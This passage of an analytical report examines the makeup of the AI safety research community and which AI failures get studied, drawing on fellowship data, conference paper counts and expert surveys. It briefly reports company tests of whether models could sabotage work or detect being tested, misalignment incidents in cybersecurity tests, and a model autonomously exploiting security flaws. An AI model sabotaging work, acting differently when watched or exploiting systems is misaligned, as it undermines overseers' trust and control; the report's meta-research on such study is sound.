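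MATS also tested a different way to choose people in cohort 10. In cohorts 7 and 8, each group of mentors had reviewed its own applicants. For cohort 10, MATS centralised the early stages and hid some information about applicants from the people judging them. A language model screened about 2,200 applications and scored those that met a minimum standard. Mentors then ranked about 600 applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers.

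MATS found no dramatic shift in outcomes by gender. Women's pass rate was about 0.2 percentage points below men's in cohorts 7 and 8 combined, and 1.3 points below in cohort 10. The margin of error on that change is more than 4 points either way, which is large given that only about 8% of applicants pass. The new process could therefore have helped or hurt women substantially without MATS being able to tell.

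MATS also collected data on race but considers these data harder to interpret because most groups are small and many applicants to cohort 9 gave no answer. This gap is serious because if race affects who studies failures such as misread dialects, nobody can estimate how much without knowing researchers' race.

The gender balance looks less unusual when compared with AI research as a whole. The World Economic Forum's *AI is showing signs of serious pro-male bias, study finds* (2019) cites an AI Now Institute review, which found that women were less than 20% of the researchers applying to leading AI conferences. More recent figures cover jobs rather than research. The journalist Josie Cox reports that women were 26% of new American hires into AI occupations in 2025, and 18% of those with the title "Member of Technical Staff", which AI companies often give to researchers and engineers. Women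 hold 29% of entry-level AI jobs at AI companies.

In cohort 10 of MATS, women were 28% of the people known to have passed, so there is little sign that newcomers to AI safety are more often men than newcomers to AI in general. The AE Studio figures suggest that people already in the field were more often men, but a survey of one forum's readers is weak evidence.

### Training and discipline

Many programmes look for people with a technical background. Anthropic, which runs its own fellowship, says that applicants need no doctorate or experience of machine learning, and lists physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity among the backgrounds of successful fellows. MATS has separate tracks for policy and governance, but for its empirical track, it scored applicants to cohort 10 with a formula:

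score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Technical execution meant machine learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they applied for, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. For example, if a computer scientist with directly relevant experience and a linguist with distant experience each scored 80 on everything before this adjustment, the computer scientist's total would be 80 and the linguist's would be 64.

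That rule makes sense for a mentor who needs someone to start running experiments next month, but less so if the field is missing failures that only a linguist would notice. In the AE Studio survey, more than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary.

MATS (2026) recommends relying less on a coding test it uses to select applicants. In cohorts 7, 8 and 9, scores on the test predicted who got in, but not how well mentors later rated their work. This evidence is limited because most people with low scores never became fellows, so MATS could not see how they would have done. Still, the test may have kept out people from less technical fields for little benefit.

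A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. This may be because such referees can judge the work well, but this pattern also favours applicants who already know people in the field.

Many applicants have advanced degrees. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, those at doctoral level rose from 20% of applicants in cohort 6 to 28% in cohort 9. (The accompanying text describes a trend in the opposite direction, and the figures for cohort 10 add up to only 75%, so it would be unwise to make much of either.)

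### Where researchers work

In ETO's data, 40% of AI safety articles had American authors, 19% had European authors and 12% had Chinese authors. Among the most cited 10% of articles, 58% had American authors and 20% had Chinese authors. Chinese authors were less common in AI safety than in AI research overall.

ETO counted only articles with an English title or abstract, so it missed work published only in Chinese. Databases like this also tend to infer an author's country from their employer. A researcher who grew up in Lagos and works at Stanford would then count as American, so these figures reflect where people work more than what they have experienced.

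A group of doctoral students in social science studied how institutions are connected, using 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They linked any two people who had written a paper together. Each link from a paper with *n* authors had a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1), so the weight was 1 for a paper with two authors and ¼ for a paper with seventeen. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network.

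A few people connect much of this network. The students measured each author's betweenness centrality, which is how often that author lies on the shortest path between two others. People with more than one affiliation across the papers were fewer than 10% of authors but over 60% of the top quarter by centrality. Most of them had moved between institutions in mid-career, often from a university to a company. Part of their overrepresentation is automatic, because someone who has published from two institutions has usually written at least two of the papers, and therefore has more co-authors than someone who wrote one.

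Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more of the papers than any other institutions, but elite universities were more central in the collaboration network. An institution scores higher on centrality when it co-authors papers with well-connected institutions. A paper written only by Anthropic employees doesn't raise Anthropic's score, however many people read it. The companies' lower rank therefore shows that they collaborate less with outsiders, but it doesn't measure their influence over what the field studies.

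The students wanted to represent what people in the field regard as its canon, so they chose the papers by hand, starting with landmark papers and checking their selection against four expert reading lists. Critics replied that 200 papers are too few, and that adding the publications of several fellowship programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. MATS alone has contributed to about 185. A larger collection could change the ranking, especially because universities may look more central than they are. A doctoral student who spends a summer at a fellowship with a company mentor may list only their university as an affiliation. The students acknowledged this problem and planned to check for it.

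Companies also influence who works in the field by hiring from fellowships. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship programme since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full time. Most of the 123 former MATS fellows who answered a 2025 survey worked at AI safety organisations, but MATS warns that its most engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply.

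### Who chooses the questions?

Fellows do much of the research but have limited control over its subject. At Anthropic, mentors propose projects, and fellows choose among them and develop them with the mentors' help. A fellow who wanted to study misread dialects would need a mentor willing to supervise the project. In the patent data on women's health, women's presence changed what a research area produced only when women led the teams. If AI safety works similarly, mentors' backgrounds matter more than fellows'. MATS's gender figures cover only applicants, not mentors.

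AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, so researchers can choose a question and do less of the work themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how much agents speed up the company's research. It estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, though running time is a poor measure of the quality of the results.

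These figures cover AI research at one company and do not separate out safety research. Anthropic's figures show a similar trend. Its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude is counted as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision.

OpenAI said in its September report of the same title that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the agents' output. A head count of researchers is therefore a better guide to who chooses the questions than to who does the work. It may also understate how much the community's makeup matters, because one person with several agents can now do far more work on a question that interests them.

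People may soon share the job of choosing research questions with AI. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model, but they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce some of the key insights behind the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

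## Which AI failures get studied, and which do not?

AI safety papers at the leading conferences are mostly about how models work internally, how to bypass their safeguards and how to train them to behave. Almost none mention race, and almost none are mainly about scheming, loss of control or biological weapons, though the field is known for worrying about those three. The measured size of each gap depends on what researchers count as safety and where they search for papers.

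### Sorting 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro collected papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics. The ethics conferences are small and supplied only 2.5% of the papers. The collection leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports.

A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. Only research on highly capable systems could count as safety, so a study of how to make a simple image classifier harder to fool, for example, belonged under reliability. Its instructions were to keep doubtful papers in safety or ethics, because a later stage could remove papers kept by mistake but could not recover lost ones. The model kept 8,374 papers.

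A second model from the same family then read those abstracts and judged how central safety or ethics was to each paper. It removed papers that mentioned the concern only in passing, which left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. It also recorded each paper's main topic, its methods, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people, and how it treated race.

To check the results, Silva and Oduro had an unrelated model repeat the work on samples. In the first stage, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time. In the second, they agreed on whether the concern was central enough to keep the paper 85% of the time, but they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance because most papers passed this test.

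One of the authors also reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's label in 96 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes they shared would have gone unnoticed. The broad totals are probably sound, but differences of a few papers between small categories mean little.

### What safety papers are about

The number of safety papers at the ten conferences rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. In 2025 there were more safety papers than ethics papers (1,213).

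| Main topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training (training a model to act as intended) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting the damage a disobedient model could do) | 2 | 0.1% |
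| Biological risks | 1 | under 0.1% |
| All other topics | 573 | 26.3% |

The three largest topics make up 72% of the papers. Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risks together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%, which Silva and Oduro call surprising. This result deserves as much attention as their findings about race, because it shows that published research does not simply reflect the catastrophes that motivate the field.

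The 28 papers are a minimum because each paper is counted only under its main topic. A paper that looks inside a model for signs of lying may be counted under interpretability, for example. Other topics also concern systems that people might struggle to supervise. Of the papers on these topics, 113 are about overseeing AI when its work is too hard for people to check, 37 are about the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents, 18 are about monitoring models, and 3 are about models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Adding these brings the total to 199, or about 9%.

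The mix of research has also changed. In 2020, more than half of safety papers were about understanding models. By 2025, about 60% were about attacking, constraining or testing them. The theory of goal-directed agents fell from 18% of safety papers to less than 1% because the field grew while the number of papers on the subject stayed about the same, going from about six a year to about eight.

A separate count from 2026 gives these topics a larger share. It covers three of the same machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, and also uses a language model to read titles and abstracts. It found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794. Safety's share was 6.1% in 2025, close to Silva and Oduro's figure, and 8.3% in 2026. The two counts used models from the same family and sorted papers into very similar classes, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement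 between more independent methods would be.

The separate count includes 101 papers on the four topics: 55 on dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, 9 on control and 3 on biological risks. These make up 4.3% of its total, more than three times the share in Silva and Oduro's data.

Either the topics grew quickly in 2026 or the two counts sorted papers differently. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences include these three, so if both counts had sorted papers the same way, at most 28 of the 101 could date from 2020 to 2025. The separate count found only nine safety papers in 2019, so at least 64 of the 101 would have to come from 2026, about 6% of that year's safety papers. That growth is possible, but the sorting probably differed too. For example, readers could class a test of whether a model can deceive its overseers as research on scheming, a test for dangerous capabilities or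 red-teaming. Even at 4.3%, these topics get much less attention than interpretability, which accounts for 28% of the papers in the separate count.

### Harm to people, and race

Silva and Oduro found that 11.3% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The share was 2% for interpretability and 22% for red-teaming, and it hardly changed as the field grew.

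The 11.3% figure shows that few safety abstracts name a specific way in which AI hurts someone. It does not show that researchers are indifferent to people, because the model was instructed not to count general references to "harmful content", or catastrophic risk on its own. An abstract that warned only of human extinction would therefore not count as mentioning harm to people.

Safety and ethics papers also use different methods. About 94% of safety papers used automated scores, while only about 1% used evidence from human participants and 0.4% audited a system. Among ethics papers, about 10% used human participants and 5% conducted an audit. A field that rarely studies people talking to AI systems may have trouble finding failures like the bank chatbot's misreading of habitual *be*, regardless of who its researchers are.

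Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, compared with 442 of the ethics papers (about 10%). Six of the eight mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a way to interpret image generators and applies it to bias, and the other draws on Indigenous thought to discuss control of advanced AI. No safety abstract mentions Black communities.

Part of this contrast is true by definition, because Silva and Oduro classify a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. They therefore offer three measures that they say do not depend on how papers are classified.

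One measure is how often safety papers mention race at all. This measure does depend on the classes, because the rules have already removed the papers most likely to mention race, but it is still informative about the papers that remain. For example, 91 of them evaluate harm and trustworthiness, a topic that Silva and Oduro define to include biased and unfair outputs, and none of the 91 covers race substantially.

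Another measure is where researchers publish work on race, which does not depend on how a language model classifies each paper. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers focused on race. The three ethics conferences published 139 of them (55%). The four machine learning conferences published 30, although they accounted for more than three-quarters of all papers.

Silva and Oduro compare the 55% with the ethics conferences' 2.5% share of all papers. A fairer comparison is with ethics papers in general, 34% of which appeared at those conferences. Research on race is therefore more concentrated there than other ethics research, but by much less than the first comparison suggests. The measure also depends partly on how papers were classified, because the model checked for race only in papers it had already classified as safety or ethics. A paper on how a skin-cancer classifier performs on dark skin could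 have been classified under reliability and missed.

The last measure is vocabulary. Only 3 of the 254 papers describe racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language and in one case alignment training, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers still presented the problem as one of ethics rather than safety.

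These papers are good evidence that researchers separate the two subjects even when a safety measure causes the harm. The count of three is weaker evidence, because the model had each paper's class when it assessed the vocabulary, and this may have influenced its assessment. Also, words such as "bias" and "discrimination" are the usual words for racial harm, so a safety researcher would probably use them too.

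Place of publication is the most convincing of the three measures, and it supports the modest conclusion that research on race is scarce in the venues that publish most safety research.

As safety research grew, so did the number of ethics papers focused on race, from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from 0.24% to 0.34% of all papers. This is some evidence against at least the simplest form of the distraction argument, but these figures can't show how much more work on race there would have been without the growth in safety research. At the machine learning and language conferences, ethics research as a whole fell to 4.2% of papers.

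### The same papers under a wider definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any research on reducing harm from AI as safety research. Under that definition, the safety and ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's data would form a single category, which would change the results considerably.

| | Safety papers only | Safety and ethics papers together |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,182 | 6,408 |
| Abstract mentions harm to people | 246 (11%) | 3,532 (55%) |
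| Mentions race | 8 (0.4%) | 450 (7%) |
| Mainly about fairness and discrimination | no such category | 1,778 (28%) |
| Mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, control or biological risks | 28 (1.3%) | 28 (0.4%) |

If existing papers on fairness and discrimination were classified as AI safety, they would make up the largest subject in the field, with more than twice as many papers as interpretability. The four catastrophic topics would look even more neglected.

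Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, used a wide definition of AI safety. They searched titles and abstracts from major machine learning and language conferences for keywords, and found that about 12% of papers in 2025 concerned AI safety. The most common topics among these papers were false information and discrimination. The 12% figure is close to the combined share of safety and ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's data for the same year, though the two definitions differ slightly in the topics they cover.

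ETO also defines AI safety broadly, as making systems work as intended "with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. Under this definition, the bank's chatbot commits a safety failure when it misreads a customer.

Researchers disagree more about which papers count as safety than about which count as ethics. Silva and Oduro compared their classes with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted many of the same papers. Silva and Oduro's ethics class included 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but their safety class included only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety. Most of the rest were under reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller counted work on making any kind of model more robust as safety. A failure studied in 2% of safety papers under one definition could therefore be studied in 0.5% or 7% under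 another.

Some failures are neglected under every definition. Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for research on how relying on AI affects people's minds and found 10 papers among about 18,000 in 2025. Two were about addiction to AI systems, and none were about deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they leave the work to AI. A keyword search will miss some relevant papers, such as one on flattering chatbots that doesn't contain the word "addiction", but a few omissions would not change the result much.

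Deskilling could happen to anyone, including the researchers, who now leave much of their own coding to AI, so a shortage of affected people in the field can't explain why nobody at these conferences wrote about it. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that such harms are hard to measure and that companies have little incentive to study them.

### What conferences leave out

Much of the research on catastrophic risks that seems to be missing from conferences appears in system cards. These are long reports in which AI companies describe the results of testing their models before release.

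A count of conference papers would leave out the safety work that AI companies report in system cards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, covers biological risks, cyberattacks and the model's ability to speed up AI research. It also raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because of recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests of whether the model could sabotage work and whether it could tell that it was being tested.

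OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can discover unknown security flaws and find ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This finding is at least as important as those in most conference papers. OpenAI published it on the day it released the model, while a conference paper might have taken most of a year to appear. System cards can also change after publication. Within three weeks, OpenAI (2026) had updated some of the alignment tests in the model's card and added new results.

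System cards are hard to count alongside papers. A single card may describe dozens of tests, some of which the company repeats for every model. Counting the card as one paper would understate the work, but counting each test as a paper would exaggerate how much of it was new. Outsiders also can't always repeat the tests, so a company's report on its own model can't fully replace research that others can check.

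Preprints and forum posts are missing from the conference counts too, unless a conference later accepts the same work. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 post, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, most of them preprints. Its author started with about 350 papers, added roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read those it confidently recognised as safety research. This method finds work that the conference counts miss, but it favours subjects connected to the first 350 papers. The author also warns that the database misses many blog posts, and readers pointed out that it lacked articles from an online journal on interpretability. An influential forum post about scheming might therefore be missing from all of these counts.

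The conference counts also leave out tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Tests for dangerous capabilities would fit well in those tracks, so there may be more than the 11 that Silva and Oduro found.

Company reports do less to fill the gap on discrimination. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched documents about seven families of models from American and Chinese companies and found that the companies had discussed discrimination and hate speech from the beginning, though the search counted even brief mentions. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how much detail companies gave. They scored 186 reports released with models on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Scores ran from 0, for no evaluation of the subject, to 3, for a fully described evaluation.

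Companies' own reports scored 0.77 on average, compared with 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. Part of that difference probably comes from how the outside studies were selected. Reuel and colleagues searched for evaluations of each subject, so they would not have found a study that ignored it, whereas a company's report could score 0 on any subject it left out.

They also found that reporting on bias had declined. Averages across companies are a poor guide to this trend because they depend on which companies released models in each period. The average bias score was 0.32 for the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 for the 11 released in the third. Comparisons within a company are more informative. Meta reported detailed bias evaluations for its early Llama models, but mentioned bias only vaguely for the most recent one in the study.

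Counting work outside conferences therefore makes catastrophic risks seem much less neglected, at least those that companies test for. It makes less difference for discrimination, on which outsiders still do the most thorough work.

### Two groups of authors

If the people who study scheming often worked with the people who study discrimination, each group could point out failures the other had missed. Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two groups work together. They used keywords and then a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at twelve conferences, and analysed the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of them.

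They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. To see what this means, write *S* for the number of links between two safety authors, *E* for links between two ethics authors, and *X* for links between the fields. Roytburg and Miller's figures are

*S* / (*S* + *X*) = 73.5%, *E* / (*E* + *X*) = 68.2%, and (*S* + *E*) / (*S* + *E* + *X*) = 83.1%.

For every 100 links between the fields, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. If authors chose collaborators without regard to field, only about 51% of links would be within a single field.

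The separation is real, but these formulas don't account for people who work in both fields. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% matched keywords from both lists, and Roytburg and Miller classed them as mixed. The three percentages are consistent only if the calculation excluded these people or assigned each of them to one side. Some may be classed as mixed only because a word such as "transparency" is common in both fields, but others must know both fields well.

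Roytburg and Miller looked at the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, were on 58% of these chains. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors, the figure was still 53%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people in AI research having a great many co-authors, rather than from a special role in linking the two fields.

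Another test measures the distance between the fields better. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the authors' field labels are shuffled at random. The fields are therefore further apart than expected by chance, but still connected.

People can also learn from research without working with its authors. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined whether AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. It compared 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, which included preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. About 40% of the safety papers referred to ethics research at least once, and 25% of the ethics papers referred to safety research.

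Most of these references were brief. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but that is harsh for a paper such as a technical study of neurons that had no reason to mention discrimination. The scores are also uncertain. The authors agreed only moderately with the model at first, and agreement rose after they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores.

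Only 163 papers engaged more closely or combined ideas from both fields. Of these, 32 mainly attacked the other field's approach, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so. Another 72 covered both fields' concerns without discussing where the fields disagree, and 59 tried to connect the two fields.

Those 59 papers were most likely to be about values. Roughly a quarter to a third of them dealt with how to train a model on people's preferences or with the moral reasoning it should follow, compared with about a tenth of disengaged papers. An engineer who wants a model to learn human values has to decide whose values to use, a question ethics researchers have studied for years. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

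## Do researchers' backgrounds predict which AI failures they study or find?

Background predicts some of what AI safety researchers are interested in, but the evidence is thin and mostly about their opinions rather than their research. Men who applied to an AI safety fellowship were more interested than women in how models work internally, and women were more interested in governance. Differences in training may explain this. AI experts who work on safety worry far more about catastrophe than those who don't. Some evidence suggests that people from different groups judge the same chatbot answers differently, but it is less clear that they look for different failures.

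### What applicants want to study

MATS compared the percentages of men and women interested in each research direction among 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 fellowships who stated their gender. Interpretability leaned most towards men, and AI governance leaned most towards women. Cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, also leaned towards women.

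Women can be more likely than men to choose a topic even if most of the people who choose it are men. The summer applicants included about 2.6 men for every woman. If that ratio held for all 719 applicants, about 200 were women. If, for example, half of the women and 30% of the men chose governance, about 100 women and 156 men would be interested in it.

MATS's organisers suggested that the differences might come from academic discipline. By their figures, men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics and about 60% in mathematics, while women make up about 60% in the humanities. An invented example shows that differences of this size could produce a sizeable gap without any effect of gender on interests:

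| | Men | Women | Interested in interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers and physicists | 400 | 100 | 60% of each gender |
| Humanities graduates | 80 | 120 | 20% of each gender |
| All applicants | 480 | 220 | 53% of men, 38% of women |

In this example, women and men with the same training have identical interests, yet the overall gap is 15 percentage points. To find out whether discipline explains the real gap, MATS would need to compare women and men with the same training, such as female and male physicists. Its comparison didn't adjust for training, and the organisers offered their explanation only as a possibility.

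The explanation also fits some topics better than others. A humanities degree is a natural route into governance, but cooperative AI relies heavily on game theory, which is mathematical. Some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance. With about 200 women and 519 men, a gap of less than about 8 percentage points could easily arise by chance on a topic that half of applicants like.

Interpretability and governance are also approaches to research, not failures. An interpretability researcher can look inside a model for signs of deception or racial stereotypes, and a governance researcher can work on rules about either. The MATS data could therefore show a gender gap in approach even if men and women worry about the same failures, or no gap even if they worry about different ones.

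### From interests to projects

Applicants do not always end up studying what they said they wanted to. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives figures for the summer 2026 cohort, whose applicants could choose several research tracks.

| Track | Applicants who chose it | Of those, received an offer | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
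| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

The offers in the table add up to 186, although only 126 people received one, because some people chose more than one track. Someone who chose both theory and policy counts under both, whichever mentor made the offer.

MATS applicants who chose the policy and strategy track were less likely to get in than those who chose the empirical track. If women still leaned towards policy in 2026, they would have had a slightly lower chance of an offer than men even if every mentor treated both alike. This might explain part of the small gap between women's and men's pass rates in that cohort, but MATS has not broken down the track figures by gender.

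MATS found that interpretability mentors put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors put more on software engineering and soft skills. A humanities graduate who wanted to work on interpretability would probably have trouble getting a place. Researchers' disciplines can therefore affect what they study through both their own interests and which mentors accept them.

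Applicants' interests also change during the application process. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* notes that some people apply to mentors they had not marked as interesting at the start. In a comment on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, someone who works in AI policy argued that a MATS cohort's interests reflect the programme and its selection process, so they are not fixed. If so, a fellowship with more governance mentors might attract people with different interests, and perhaps more women.

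In the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors included about twelve men for every woman, compared with about four and a half among applicants. But the two groups don't seem to have disagreed much about priorities. For summer 2024, both groups put understanding existing models ahead of controlling AI, and both put theory last.

### Control or coexistence?

In Berg and colleagues' survey of alignment researchers, women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as fundamentally about controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were also more likely to want a more multidisciplinary field, and slightly less likely to think alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering.

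MATS's organisers saw a link between the first of these results and women's greater interest in cooperative AI. The link is plausible, because someone who hopes to coexist with AI systems has a good reason to study cooperation. But the survey included only about a dozen women, so a single different answer to a yes-or-no question would have changed the percentage of women saying yes by about 8 points.

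Discipline could also explain these results. A philosopher of either gender has an obvious reason to doubt that alignment researchers need an engineering degree. If more of the women than the men in the survey came from outside engineering, the gender gap on that question might disappear among people with the same training.

Researchers' attitudes are also weak predictors of what they work on. A researcher who hopes for coexistence with AI may still spend two years building tools to control it, because she thinks they will be needed first or because that was the job she could get.

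Berg and colleagues also measured personality and moral values, which are closer to worldview. A statistical model using these scores predicted researchers' opinions about alignment better than chance. How much a person valued liberty was the most useful score for predicting support for a pause in AI development.

The survey has one result about which research people favour. Respondents who preferred smaller rewards now to larger ones later tended to be more supportive of theoretical work on alignment (*r* = 0.19, *p* = 0.03). Berg and colleagues suggest that people who care less about the future may feel less urgency, and so be happier with work that takes longer to produce results. But the correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in support for theory. The survey also compared so many traits and opinions that a few correlations this strong would probably appear by chance.

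Studies of the public are much larger. Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* describes a survey of about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada, in which women were on average more sceptical of AI than men. Differences in attitudes to risk and in exposure helped explain the gap. The same gap may not exist among AI safety researchers, because people of either gender who join the field are probably more worried about AI than most.

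### Does knowing more about AI safety go with more concern?

People's work may predict their concerns better than their gender does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, on how well they knew certain AI safety ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risks. The table shows average agreement with four of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

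| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

On the first three statements, the safety researchers' average answers differ from those of both other groups by more than a point. But every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, so the figures probably come from only seven people. Most of the survey's safety researchers had also taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, where they may have read and discussed the same arguments.

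Field mainly wanted to know whether sceptics knew the ideas they were rejecting. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the tendency of advanced AI systems to pursue certain sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off, whatever their final goals. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (*r* = −0.23).

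This correlation is weak and accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Much of it may come from the safety researchers, whose job involves knowing these terms and who nearly all worry about catastrophe. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, that difference alone could produce more than half of the correlation.

Another of Field's results holds up better. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. The safety researchers' average on that statement is so low that none of them can have agreed with it. But even if all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to only a little over 20%. That is still about half the rate among people who didn't know about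 it, although it would be based on fewer than twenty people.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But people already worried about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. In a small experiment within the survey, participants read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. A five-minute reading is a weak test of what years of training might do, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage.

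Field's survey is about how experts judge risks, not whether they choose to study them. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but few worked on safety. The results are not broken down by gender, so they cannot show whether women and men in the same job answered differently.

### What 272 experts ranked highest

A larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), did ask about gender. It asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

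The experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over the next five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. Three risks tied for first place, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic):

- AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons;
- competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems;
- people using AI for cyberattacks or weapons.

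Concentration of power came next at 3.47, then false information at 3.44. These differences are far too small for the order to mean much.

Each expert also picked up to three risks that worried them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by only 27% of experts. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a worry but twentieth for severity. One reason may be that experts rated severity only for risks they knew about but could pick any of the 24 as a worry.

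The panel was 68% men and 26% women. Of those whose region is known, 79% were from North America or Europe, and only two people were from Africa. Saeri and colleagues give these figures in a supplement but do not compare the ratings by gender, region or employer. Their data are online, so other researchers could make the comparison if the files record each expert's background. MIT's website about the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, groups them by industry and type of organisation instead.

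An analyst could compare women's and men's ratings for some risks but not others. About 100 experts claimed expertise in discrimination, and if a quarter of them were women, a large gap would be detectable. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, so the same share would be about nine women, too few for the comparison. Comparing experts by employer would be harder still, because only nine people on the whole panel worked for companies developing the most advanced AI.

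An analyst comparing women's and men's answers should use those from the first round. In later rounds of the Delphi process, experts had seen what the others thought, and some may have moved towards the average, which might have hidden part of any initial disagreement between women and men.

The survey also recorded which risks each expert claimed expertise in, which is closer to what they study than how severe they judge each risk to be. Of the experts, 46% claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals and 37% in unfair discrimination. An analyst could check whether women were more likely than men to claim either one. This would be a loose measure of what people study, because the average expert claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks, and few people do research on that many subjects.

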